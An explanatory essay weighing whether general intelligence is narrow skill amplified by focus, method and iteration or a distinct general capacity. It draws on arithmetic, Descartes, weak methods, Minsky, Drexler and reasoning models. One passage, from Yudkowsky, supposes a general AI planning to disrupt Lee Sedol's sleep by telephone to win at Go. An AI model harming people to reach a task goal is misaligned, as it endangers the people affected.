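# Is general intelligence amplified narrow skill or a distinct capacity?

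## What is in dispute

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out many different kinds of task, including tasks that evolution did not prepare a creature for. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection shaped their ancestors to forage and live in small groups, yet people now prove theorems, transplant kidneys and land probes on Mars. Psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what produces these achievements. Some think modest, specific abilities are enough, provided people apply them with care and correct their mistakes. Others think people must also have a general ability to reason or learn. A third group denies that human intelligence is general.

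Part of the difficulty is what "general" means. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. This definition is useful here because it leaves open the mechanism, which is what people disagree about. But humans may not meet the definition if "any domain" is read strictly, and a looser reading needs a rule for which domains count.

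### A multiplication on paper

Few people know offhand what 47 × 86 is, but almost everyone who went to school can work it out with a pencil. The usual way is to multiply 47 by 6 and then by 80, and add the results. Seven sixes are 42, so you write 2 and carry 4. Four sixes are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so the first row is 282. The second row starts with a 0 on the right to mark the tens. Seven eights are 56, so you write 6 and carry 5. Four eights are 32, and the carried 5 makes 37, so the second row is 3,760. The two rows add up to 4,042.

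Only four products came from memory: 7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 4 × 8. Recalling them is a narrow skill, an ability that works on one limited kind of task. Splitting the numbers by place value, carrying, and adding the rows is a method, a reusable procedure for applying skills. Recalling every product of two two-digit numbers would require memorising 8,100 entries, but someone using the method needs only the hundred entries of a times table and some easy addition. The method also works on numbers of any length.

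The rest is focus, which means keeping attention on a goal and on the current part of the problem despite distraction. The pupil has to keep the carried 4 in mind while recalling 4 × 6, and remember that the second row is in tens. A pupil who forgets the 0 gets 376 for that row and 658 for the total.

A check can catch such slips. In an old one, called casting out nines, you add the digits of each number until a single digit remains, then see whether the small numbers multiply correctly. Here 47 gives 2, 86 gives 5, and 2 × 5 is 10, which gives 1. The correct answer, 4,042, also gives 1. But so does the wrong answer, 658, because moving digits one place to the left doesn't change their sum. A rough estimate (50 × 90 is 4,500) exposes that mistake. Trying, checking and correcting in this way is called iteration, and with enough of it even a careless pupil can become fairly reliable.

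Focus also matters outside arithmetic. Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) describes how she read text by GPT-2, an early AI text generator. The samples looked normal when she skimmed them, but when she read attentively she found unicorns that had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, though her knowledge of unicorns had not changed. This is one reader's report about herself, and either side of the dispute can use it. Attention may have let her apply ordinary skills properly, or it may have switched on a separate ability to reason.

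### Who invented the procedure, and who decides to use it

So far the example supports the view that small abilities are enough, but the pupil learned the method from a teacher. Somebody had to invent it, and the pupil still has to know when it applies.

The written procedures for arithmetic took a long time and many people to invent. Al-Uqlidisi wrote the earliest surviving book on the Indian system of numerals around the middle of the tenth century, according to *The Arabic numeral system*, an article in MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews. People had been calculating on a board covered with dust, because their procedures required them to move figures about and rub some of them out. Al-Uqlidisi showed how to adapt the procedures to pen and paper, and the same treatise describes casting out nines, according to MacTutor's *Abu'l Hasan Ahmad ibn Ibrahim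 Al-Uqlidisi*. In 1960 the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to multiply two-digit numbers with three multiplications instead of four, which pupils had not come across in centuries of following the school procedure. For 47 × 86 the three are 4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 6 = 42 and (4 + 7) × (8 + 6) = 154. Subtracting 32 and 42 from 154 leaves 80, the number of tens, and 3,200 + 800 + 42 is 4,042.

Knowing when to multiply is a simpler case of the same difficulty. To count the seats in a hall with 47 rows of 86, a pupil must multiply. To count the seats in two halls, one with 47 seats and one with 86, the pupil must add. A hall whose rows get longer towards the back needs a different calculation. None of these descriptions contains the word "multiply", so perfect technique does not help a pupil who cannot tell them apart.

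There are two main accounts of this. On the amplification view, general intelligence is mainly narrow skills extended by focus, method and iteration. Its supporters can say that recognizing a multiplication problem is one more narrow skill, which pupils learn from many corrected examples, and that the procedure was invented through a long series of small changes, as people kept the ones that worked. On the distinct-capacity view, general intelligence requires a general-purpose ability to reason or learn, in addition to narrow skills and methods. Its supporters say that people use this ability to see the structure of an unfamiliar problem and devise a procedure for it, and that a longer list of skills does not explain how anyone chooses among them.

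The specialisation view holds that human intelligence is itself specialised, so there is no general intelligence to explain. It therefore rejects the question that both of the other views try to answer. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues defend it at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). One of their co-authors, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gave a short version in a webcast quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025). He argued that people seem general to themselves because the only problems they can take in are the ones they can think of. In the present example, a proponent might point out that a pocket calculator finds 4,042 at once, while a person needs paper and half a minute.

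LeCun's favourite illustration is chess, which he thinks people play badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that we should be amazed that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering (reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). This is a good reply to the charge that humans are merely poor calculators. It is weaker support for a distinct capacity, because many people revised chess over centuries to reach its present form, as they did with long multiplication.

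The amplification view and the distinct-capacity view are also harder to separate than they look. The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two models. In one, a single efficient algorithm, not assembled from narrower ones, handles all the domains that matter in the real world. In the other, general intelligence comes from combining many narrow problem-solvers. Yet something in the combined system must still select the right problem-solver for each problem, or generate a new one, and the essay suggests that a general intelligence might simply be an algorithm for doing that. If the selector works on every kind of problem, it begins to resemble the general-purpose ability that the amplification view was supposed to do without. Defenders of that view therefore need to explain selection in terms of skills and methods that people learn piece by piece.

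The two models make different predictions. With a single algorithm, getting better at prediction in one domain should improve prediction in many others, whereas with an ensemble, a learner in most cases has to learn each new domain separately. Psychologists use the term far transfer for improvement on tasks that differ greatly from those practised, and evidence about it bears directly on which model is right. The essay's author calls the argument exploratory and is not confident of it.

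### Descartes on method and on reason

René Descartes's *Discourse on Method* (1637) contains both lines of thought. Part One opens by claiming that good sense, the power to judge well and to tell true from false, is naturally equal in everyone. Descartes argues that people's opinions differ because they direct their thoughts along different routes. He says that having a good mind is not enough, and that "the main thing is to apply it well" (Ian Johnston's translation). Those who go slowly and keep to the right road get further than those who run and stray from it. Descartes says he often wished for quicker thoughts or a better memory, and he credits his progress to a method he was lucky enough to find.

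Part Two of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* is an excellent early statement of what method and patience can do. It gives four rules: accept nothing as true unless it is clearly so, divide each difficulty into as many parts as possible, begin with what is simplest and work up by degrees to what is complex, and review everything so completely that nothing is left out. His model is geometry, where long chains of easy steps lead to the hardest proofs, and he hoped that everything people can know might follow in the same way. In arithmetic, he says, a child who has added correctly by the rules has found out all that the human mind can find out about that sum. He reports that after two or three months of practice he solved several problems he had thought very difficult.

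In Part Five, however, Descartes proposes two tests for telling a human being from a machine built to look and act like one. The first is conversation. A machine might utter words when touched in a certain spot, but it could not arrange words to answer the sense of everything said in its presence. The second is breadth. A machine might do several things as well as people or better, as a clock keeps time better than we can, but it would fail at others. Descartes calls reason "a universal instrument which can serve in all sorts of encounters", whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He concludes that it is "morally impossible" (impossible for all practical purposes) for a machine to contain enough arrangements to act in all the events of life as reason lets us act.

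That argument needs two premises, and both are open to attack. The first, that every action requires its own arrangement of parts, is false of computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single fixed mechanism that can carry out any procedure written down for it. His result does not explain where the procedures come from, so a Cartesian can still ask who invents them. The specialisation view denies the second premise, that human beings cope with all the events of life. Language models now give relevant answers to most of what people type to them, so the conversation test no longer separates people from machines as Descartes expected, but the breadth test remains viable.

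Parts One and Two of the *Discourse on Method* are consistent with Part Five. Descartes thought that everyone has reason, the universal instrument, and that method teaches people to use it properly. Anyone who claims him as a forerunner of the amplification view has to take his rules and leave out the equal share of reason they were meant to guide.

### Three questions that people run together

One question is what makes human intelligence so much more general than that of other apes. Another is why some people do better than others across many different tasks. A third is what a machine would need to be general. People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

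Descartes distinguished what the human species shares from how individuals differ. He held that reason exists whole in each person, and that people differ only in things such as speed, imagination and memory. The distinction holds whether or not he was right that everyone has reason equally. If every person had some general capacity to exactly the same degree, it would produce no differences between people, and comparing their test scores could not reveal it. Conversely, a difference in health or schooling could raise or lower a person's scores on every test without being what made the species general. So the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and g, the statistical factor that summarises it, mainly describe differences between people. For example, two pupils may know the same tables and the same method, while one is quicker and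 makes fewer mistakes. Explaining that gap does not explain why both can learn long multiplication and a chimpanzee cannot.

The question about the species is also ambiguous. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that people conflate the wide range of things an average educated adult can do with the human ability to specialise in fields such as medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. They reject both as proof that humans are general, but the distinction is useful even to someone who disagrees with them. No single person masters all these fields, so if the evidence for human generality is what humanity has done as a whole, teaching, writing and the division of labour may explain part of that generality.

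A machine need not resemble a person in either respect. Discussions of AI often assume what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls a linear model, in which all intelligent beings fall roughly on a single scale of intelligence, with humans as an important benchmark. If that model is wrong, a machine could be far better than people at calculation and worse than a child at something else, and it would make little sense to ask where on the scale it becomes general.

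It also matters whether a general machine must do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. A calculator does 47 × 86 straight away. A machine that learned long multiplication from one textbook and bookkeeping from another would be showing a different ability, and its sample efficiency, or how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill, would matter. According to the essay *Large language models are general but not that general*, language models know far more kinds of thing than earlier AI programs did but remain far less general than people. When a leading laboratory wants one to do well at a specific task, its researchers may have to laboriously find or generate data for it. That looks more like adding skills one at a time than like quick general learning, but it describes how engineers have built these systems and does not settle what a machine would need in principle.

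### Some terms from AI

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and repeating.

Given "47 × 86 =", a language model can try to produce the answer directly, roughly like a person who must answer without paper. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* separates what a system achieves in a single pass through its network from what it achieves when it can call the network repeatedly. Writing out reasoning is a simple way to get repeated calls. When the model writes "47 × 6 = 282", that line becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next line, so the partial result stays available. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers.

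Much of that training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The developers give the model a problem and let it make many attempts. An automatic check compares each final answer with the correct one, 4,042, and rewards the attempts that match. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The plain version doesn't check the intermediate steps, so an attempt with two errors that happen to cancel gets the same reward as a flawless one. The procedure also needs problems whose answers a program can check, so it is easier to use for arithmetic than for judging a novel.

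A verifier is anything that can tell a correct step or answer from a wrong one. Answer keys and software tests are verifiers. Casting out nines is also a verifier, but it misses some wrong answers, as the pupil with 658 found.

A model's harness is the software around it. The harness gives the model tools and memory, lets it retry, and may divide the task into parts. If the harness includes a calculator, a correct answer to the seating problem no longer shows that the model can multiply. The model still has to recognise that the rows and seats call for multiplication and pass the right numbers to the calculator.

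A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Its scores depend on the model, the harness and the number of attempts allowed. They also reflect only the abilities that the tasks test. A thousand problems like "47 × 86" would measure multiplication quite well, but not whether the system knows when to multiply.

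## The case that general intelligence is amplified narrow skill

Supporters of the amplification view start from how little a person can do in a single act of thought. Someone recalls a product, sees that two shapes match, or thinks of a word that goes with another. Each act is quick, works on one kind of material and sometimes goes wrong. The argument that leads from there to mathematics and engineering has five steps:

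1. Single acts of thought are narrow and fallible.
2. Focus keeps one act after another aimed at the same goal, so their results can add up.
3. Methods put the acts in order, carry results forward and check them.
4. Writing keeps what memory would lose, and iteration repairs mistakes, so a chain of acts can grow about as long as people have time for.
5. The hard problems that people have solved all break down into chains like this.

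If that is right, people needed no further faculty to solve them. This conclusion rests on economy, so it shows only that nothing yet requires a general-purpose capacity, not that none exists. Step 5 is also the hardest to establish, because even when every step of a proof is easy, someone had to find those steps among all the easy ones that lead nowhere.

### Attention and autopilot

Sarah Constantin's experience with GPT-2 illustrates what focus contributes. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she writes that some of her acquaintances couldn't find flaws in its text even when they looked for them. She concludes that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, "against humans on autopilot".

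She also thinks that people on autopilot produce a lot of language in much the same way. She cites the economist Robin Hanson, who had graded student essays over eighteen years as a professor. Hanson says that the median student mostly learns which words go together, and that most students get an exam question wrong when the correct answer differs from the one those associations suggest. Answering this way is pattern completion, which is also what GPT-2 did. Hanson calls it "babbling" and finds it in polite conversation and in pundits' remarks on subjects they don't understand.

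The evidence is anecdotal, and some of it is weak. Constantin reports that job applicants who failed a simple mathematics problem had seemed as bright in conversation as those who solved it. Several readers replied that they can usually tell the two groups apart in conversation, and she conceded that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed.

Constantin does not support the amplification view. She held that machine learning at the time could do effortless pattern recognition, but that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond it. Constantin (2017), in *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, had already said that older planning programs don't reason either, because they follow procedures that programmers put there, while people generate their own. Defenders of a distinct capacity can cite this, though defenders of amplification can stress that the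 missing ingredient she names is attention. She thought it might be an open question what a brain does when it tries hard.

Constantin does quote one observation that supports the amplification view. The psychologist William James wrote that nobody sustains voluntary attention for more than a few seconds at a time, and that what feels like sustained attention is a series of efforts to bring the topic back to mind. If James was right, focus is itself a kind of iteration, in which a person notices that the mind has wandered and returns it to the task. Constantin also cites findings that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully, but in 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled data from the best-known experiment and sixteen attempts to repeat it, and found no effect on how many problems people solved.

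### Slow thinking as a chain of fast thoughts

Many psychologists divide reasoning into Type 1 processes, which are fast, automatic and associative, and Type 2 processes, which are slow, effortful and rule-based. Mugg (2015) describes this division in *How Many Minds Do We Need?* before proposing a one-system account. If slow reasoning came from a separate system, that system would be an obvious candidate for the distinct capacity.

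The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues that slow reasoning consists largely of fast operations. Its main example is working out 17 × 24 mentally, which breaks into easy products much as 47 × 86 did on paper. It is slow because the person has to hold one partial result, 10 × 24 = 240, in working memory (the small mental store for current thoughts) while getting the rest. The essay also breaks down ten of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's examples of effortful thought. To count the letter "a" on a page, for instance, a reader keeps attention on the letters, recognises each "a" automatically and adds one to a running total.

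These breakdowns are plausible, but they come from introspection, and the essay's author is unsure what happens in one of the ten (searching memory to identify a surprising sound). The examples are also weak tests of the theory. Watching clowns, keeping up a fast walk and parking in a narrow space all take effort, but none requires inventing a procedure. The author also grants that slow reasoning has some components of its own, the memory store and whatever manipulates its contents. So even on this account, a person has something besides narrow skills, though it is modest.

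*What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?* gives an even simpler account. Its author watched their own thinking during problem-solving exercises and found that almost all of it consisted of finding nearby associated concepts and directing attention to more distant ones. They then ask how different this is from GPT-2.

A game-playing program gives a cleaner measurement of what chaining adds. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* contrasts the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with the program's performance when it also searches. The network suggests good moves without looking ahead, and the search explores where those moves lead over the next several turns. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues reported that the network of a later version, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. The network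 alone rated slightly below the version that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. Adding search raised its rating far above that of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

AlphaGo Zero's fast, fallible skill improved enormously through a method and many repetitions, but even with search it played only Go. It also had the exact rules of the game, so it could try out moves without risk and know for certain who had won. General intelligence means breadth, so the amplification view needs methods that work across subjects.

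### Weak methods

AI researchers were writing such methods down in the 1950s. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its problem-solving procedure separate from its information about any particular problem. Newell later called such procedures weak methods. A weak method needs very little knowledge of the task, so people can use it almost anywhere, but it is often slow and isn't guaranteed to succeed. One example is generate-and-test, which means trying something, seeing whether it works, and trying something else if it doesn't. Long multiplication is a strong method, which is quick and reliable but works on only one kind of problem.

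The main weak method in the General Problem Solver was means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes the new goal.

The Tower of Hanoi is a good puzzle to try it on. A small, a medium and a large disk are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disk is on A and should be on C. The medium disk is in its way, so the new goal is to move the medium disk to B. The small disk is on top of the medium one and has to stay off B, so it goes to C, and the medium disk goes to B. Now the small disk blocks C, so it moves to B, on top of the medium disk, and the large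 disk moves to C. The most important remaining difference is that the medium disk is on B, so the small disk moves to A, the medium disk to C, and the small disk to C. The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

The solver made each small decision with the same short rule, and it needed no overall plan or insight into towers. Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with records of people thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems, and many of the steps matched.

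However, the rule depended on somebody first deciding that the large disk matters most. A solver that gave priority to the small disk would move it straight to C, then have to move it off again before the medium disk could go there. When George Ernst and Newell applied the General Problem Solver to eleven kinds of task in the 1960s, they had to describe each one for the program, including which differences to look for and which actions reduce them. They had therefore done much of what we would call understanding the problem before the program started.

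Weak methods also break down when there are too many possibilities. If a problem takes ten steps and offers 20 choices at each, there are about ten trillion sequences to try. Someone who can recognise the two most promising choices at each step has to consider only 1,024. That recognition is a narrow skill, learned from experience with the subject. It makes the search short enough to finish, and searching makes up for mistakes in recognition. The amplification view is most persuasive here, because it explains why experts need both knowledge and patience.

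Means-ends analysis can be described in a few sentences, and a computer of the 1950s could run it. A defender of the distinct-capacity view might say that a method which works on nearly everything is the general-purpose ability they had in mind. If that ability is no more than means-ends analysis, the two views barely disagree.

### Minds and services made of parts

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) extends the idea from problem-solving to the whole mind. Minsky proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, which he calls agents, none of which is intelligent. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder turns on three others (Begin, Add and End). Add turns on Find, Get and Put, and these turn on simpler agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder by itself only turns on other agents, so the ability to build towers belongs to the whole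 arrangement.

Minsky thought that intelligence gets its power from the variety of its parts, which he called agents, and not from any single principle. He was proposing a design, and he offered little experimental evidence that brains contain such agents. His proposal still weakens one argument for a distinct capacity, namely that any ability that looks unified from outside must have a single cause.

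Eric Drexler made a related proposal for machines in *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019). A service, in his sense, is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with bounded time and resources. He argues that a large enough collection of services would amount to general intelligence if it includes services that develop new ones. When a customer asks for something no existing service can do, the development services gather data, train a new system and test it. No part of the collection has to be a general agent with its own goals, which is why the proposal interested people who worry about controlling AI.

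Drexler's collection is general because it can extend itself, so its generality depends on the development services. Drexler treats AI research as a set of narrower technical tasks that engineers can automate separately. But if the automated set can produce a competent system for any new task, it meets Bakshi's definition of general intelligence. The original question of whether narrow parts are enough to produce general intelligence then remains, but it is about AI research instead of human thought.

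### Writing and long reasoning traces

People can hold only a few items in working memory, which limits how long a chain of thought they can manage unaided. Writing down each result removes most of that limit. The writer needs to think about only a small part of the problem at a time, and can come back the next day or hand the page to a colleague.

For a language model, the corresponding aid is the intermediate text it writes before answering. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, an idealised transformer (the network design behind current language models) can't solve certain problems that need many steps in sequence if it has to answer immediately. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if it can write intermediate steps, and their number can grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem (its square or cube, say), it can solve every problem that an ordinary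 computer solves in polynomial time.

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on the online forum LessWrong, made a similar point in reply to another commentator, who had argued that intelligence consists of qualitatively distinct functions, so making models larger would not be enough. Nesov answered that AI researchers design training processes rather than minds, and that a simple process can produce complicated results, as natural selection did with the human mind. For larger training runs to have a chance of reaching general intelligence, the process has to keep working at larger scale, the model has to be able to represent the necessary computations, and new capabilities have to appear at a scale people can afford. Nesov thinks long reasoning traces probably meet the second requirement, "given the right model weights" (the numbers that training adjusts).

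Nesov claims that some setting of the weights would make a model's written reasoning generally intelligent, which doesn't mean that any training run will find it. He says explicitly that he is describing a necessary condition and not making a forecast. The other commentator agrees that simple training finds diverse functions but sees no strong reason to expect it to find all the ones that matter.

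Nesov suggests that ordinary training on text improves a model's fast responses, and that reinforcement learning might then combine these into slow reasoning that works in general. Slow reasoning would then not have to appear ready-made. Reasoning models are a test of this idea, and the early evidence is mixed. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a researcher says that these models are more accurate, but that much of the reasoning they write isn't useful and can be removed. If so, their answers don't depend on every step in the text.

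### What selects the method?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected to the theory that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. He argued that people can consult rules well or badly, so if doing it well required consulting another rule, the chain would never end and nobody could begin to act. The amplification view's difficulty with selection seems to lead to the same regress, because if selecting a method takes another method, that one must be selected too.

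Supporters can reply that the regress stops at recognition. A problem reminds people of others, and a method comes to mind without their using another method to choose it. According to *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, for somebody to correct a mistaken first impression, an automatic process has to recognise that a rule applies, the person has to know a better procedure, and earlier experience has to have linked the two. The essay quotes the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who compares slow reasoning to an ad hoc committee that something rapid and preconscious assembles for a particular problem and that disbands afterwards. Evans thinks the feeling of choosing the course of our thoughts is an illusion.

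If selection is a learned skill, it should fail the way learned skills do, and it does. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone new to the problem first thinks the ball costs 10 cents. That would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Adults who make this mistake can do the subtraction, but nothing in the question prompts them to check.

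Selection also depends heavily on familiar content. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they should turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Few correctly choose E and 7. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida the same problem with a different rule, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. If people solved such problems with a general ability to see logical structure, they should have done equally well on both versions. Their much better results on the beer version are what we would expect if they had learned from experience what to look for.

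Minsky also suggests in his book how selection could improve. When Jean Piaget poured water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, younger children usually said there was now more water, and older ones that the amount was the same. Minsky supposes that a younger child can already compare heights, compare widths and remember that nobody added any water, but relies on height whenever the three disagree. The older child has a new manager in charge of height and width. When those two conflict, the manager favors neither, and the child relies on the memory that no water was added. Minsky calls the general idea Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert. It holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing what a person already knows.

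I think this reply shows that the regress doesn't prove general intelligence needs a separate faculty, but it explains less well what people do with new problems. Suppose the hall whose rows get longer towards the back has 47 rows, with 20 seats in the front row and one more in each row after that, so the last has 66. A patient pupil can add the 47 numbers. But the first and last rows have 86 seats between them, and so do the second and second-to-last. If you join the hall to a second copy of itself, turned back to front, every row has 86 seats. The two halls together have 47 × 86 = 4,042 seats, so one has 2,021.

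A pupil who has seen this trick before may recognise where to use it, but the first person to think of it had no such memory. That person may have tried small cases until a pattern appeared, which would be generate-and-test. But there are countless things to try with 47 numbers, and saying that a good one came to mind because it resembled something familiar doesn't explain which resemblances people notice. The reply also doesn't explain what does the learning. People learn when to multiply, apologise or prune a rose, and whatever lets them learn all these cues does not itself look like a narrow skill.

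### A general algorithm or general data

At this point supporters of amplification can accept that people have a general way of learning and argue about how much it explains. A comment on LessWrong puts the choice as two formulas, in a frame that its writer does not fully endorse:

- General intelligence = (general learning algorithm) + (data)
- General intelligence = (learning algorithm) + (general data)

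People who favour the general algorithm are impressed that a brain which evolved in Africa could solve problems as unfamiliar as those of the moon landing. People who favour general data note that the United States put German engineers in charge because they already had experience with rockets. Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, they also think that civilisation may do more than the individual brain to solve problems. When language models do badly on unfamiliar problems, this suggests to the first group that the models lack something essential, while the second group points out that people do badly on such problems too.

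The amplification view fits the general-data formula much better. That formula still includes a learning algorithm, but the algorithm can be ordinary, and the breadth comes from everything people have the chance to learn.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that learning is a search through possible small programs for ones that solve particular problems. He says the brain stores a tremendous number of these special cases and recombines them when something new comes up, and "there is no general master algorithm". Patel objected that his smart friends seem to have more general horsepower, not just a longer list of tricks. Branwen answered that they have more computing power to search with. In a later note, he compares such people to a newer graphics chip, which trains better networks than an old one only because it does the same multiplications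 faster.

The chip is a good answer to Patel, since it shows how someone could be better at everything without a special ingredient. Branwen's other argument is weaker. He says there is no spot in the brain where damage destroys fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). But Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues found in 2010 that damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted how much fluid intelligence patients lost, while damage elsewhere did not. Those regions are too spread out to be the single "IQ gland" that Branwen was denying, but the finding also counts against the ability being spread evenly over the whole brain. And a search that can find programs for any sort of problem is itself a general procedure, even if a simple one.

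Brain research does not force a choice between the general-algorithm and general-data formulas. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that evolution built most of the mind's machinery for specific jobs with the "universal learner" hypothesis, that one learning algorithm produces most of the mind's abilities. This hypothesis seems to support the general-algorithm formula, but it also fits the general-data one, because if the same algorithm learns vision, speech and algebra, the differences between those abilities must come largely from what it learned from. A general algorithm also need not be simple. Yudkowsky (2002) describes general intelligence as a system of interdependent processes, each internally specialised, though the LessWrong comment associates this AI theorist's later writing with the general-algorithm side.

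The formulas do lead to different expectations about new tasks. If the algorithm matters most, a better one should reduce the experience a learner needs for almost everything. Forethought, a research organisation, relies on this in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*. Today's methods might need millions of recorded examples of every job, but Forethought expects AI systems that are superhuman at AI research to invent a learning algorithm that needs far fewer. Someone who thinks data matters more can reply that for much skilled work, nobody has recorded the relevant experience, so even a very efficient learner would have to gather it.

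## The case for a distinct general-purpose capacity

Defenders of the distinct-capacity view agree that general intelligence takes more than skills and methods, but disagree about what else people have. Some mean a central ability to learn new subjects, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Others mean a way of reasoning that a mind has either completely or not at all, a faculty for judging ideas that is separate from whatever produces them, or the ability to learn a lot from little experience. Any one of these could exist without the rest. For example, someone might learn quickly but judge their own ideas poorly.

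### Learning what evolution did not teach

To explain what he means by general intelligence, Yudkowsky points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside to strengthen it. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people learn a far wider range of subjects, and natural selection can't have prepared them for each one separately. He concludes that some set of changes gave humans a capacity to learn that works in almost any subject.

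*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been and find a way around rush-hour traffic. Alice would have to memorise 190 routes to travel between any two of twenty places, while Beth needs one map.

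Beth is like the pupil who learns long multiplication instead of memorizing 8,100 products, so a supporter of amplification can say she simply has a better method. The distinct-capacity view depends on the stronger claim that people can make such a map for a subject nobody has mapped before.

Yudkowsky argues that one capacity could help with so many subjects because they share hidden parts. A ship's captain and a smith both break a long plan into smaller manoeuvres and correct their movements as they go, though their work would have seemed entirely different to an ancient Greek. If human brains do these two things better than chimpanzee brains, people will be better at both trades, even though our ancestors didn't evolve to work metal.

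General knowledge also lets people make plans that draw on several subjects. AlphaGo considered only legal moves. Yudkowsky points out that a general system trying to beat Lee Sedol might work out that he would play worse after a bad night's sleep, and that a telephone call could wake him. To form that plan, the system would have to understand people, sleep and telephones.

Yudkowsky thinks we underestimate how much different tasks have in common, because their surface differences are easier to see than the mental work they share. But people have also overestimated the overlap. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that many researchers in the 1970s believed chess required the whole range of rational thought. Newell's list of what it involved included planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. People do use all of these when they play, but Deep Blue,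 a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yudkowsky accepts that some tasks, such as Go, have specialised solutions.

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that something broad sets humans apart, since humans could not have evolved separate adaptations for surgery, algebra and rocketry. It is weaker evidence about what that something is. Yudkowsky's own list of possible causes includes new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and "other resources". A supporter of amplification could accept that list and argue that longer attention and language account for most of the difference. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that nobody yet has a mature theory of generality.

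### Is generality all or nothing?

The supplement also holds that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could not even play checkers, whereas later versions of AlphaGo's algorithm learned chess and Atari video games as well as Go, though they had to train separately on each. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, disagrees. He thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that systems without it work in a fundamentally different way from systems with it.

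His main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, like the mechanism Turing described in 1936, it can carry out any procedure written down for it, given enough memory and time. For example, a machine might have to check whether every opening bracket in a formula has a closing one. If it has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, it can keep count only up to some depth, and it will fail on formulas nested more deeply. With an unlimited tape to read and write, and a suitable set of rules, it can check any formula and imitate any other computer. No known machine can compute anything that this one can't.

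Ruthenis argues that human thought is universal in a similar way. People can model any mathematical object, using pen and paper when their memory runs out. They also compress what they know, treating a long series of chess moves as a strategy and a mass of traders as a market. Strategies and markets follow their own rules, which people can also learn. Since the world has many levels like these, he thinks a mind limited to certain kinds of abstraction would get stuck.

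In the discussion under his essay, Ruthenis imagines somebody who has forgotten all about tic-tac-toe, hears the rules, and has an hour to prepare for games against a machine that moves at random. He expects them to win easily, mainly by reasoning from the rules rather than by playing practice games in their head. They can see that the centre is a good square because four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the other squares. This is a good example of planning without practice, but the person has forgotten only one game. They still know how to count lines on a grid, and have probably learned from other games that squares with more options are worth taking.

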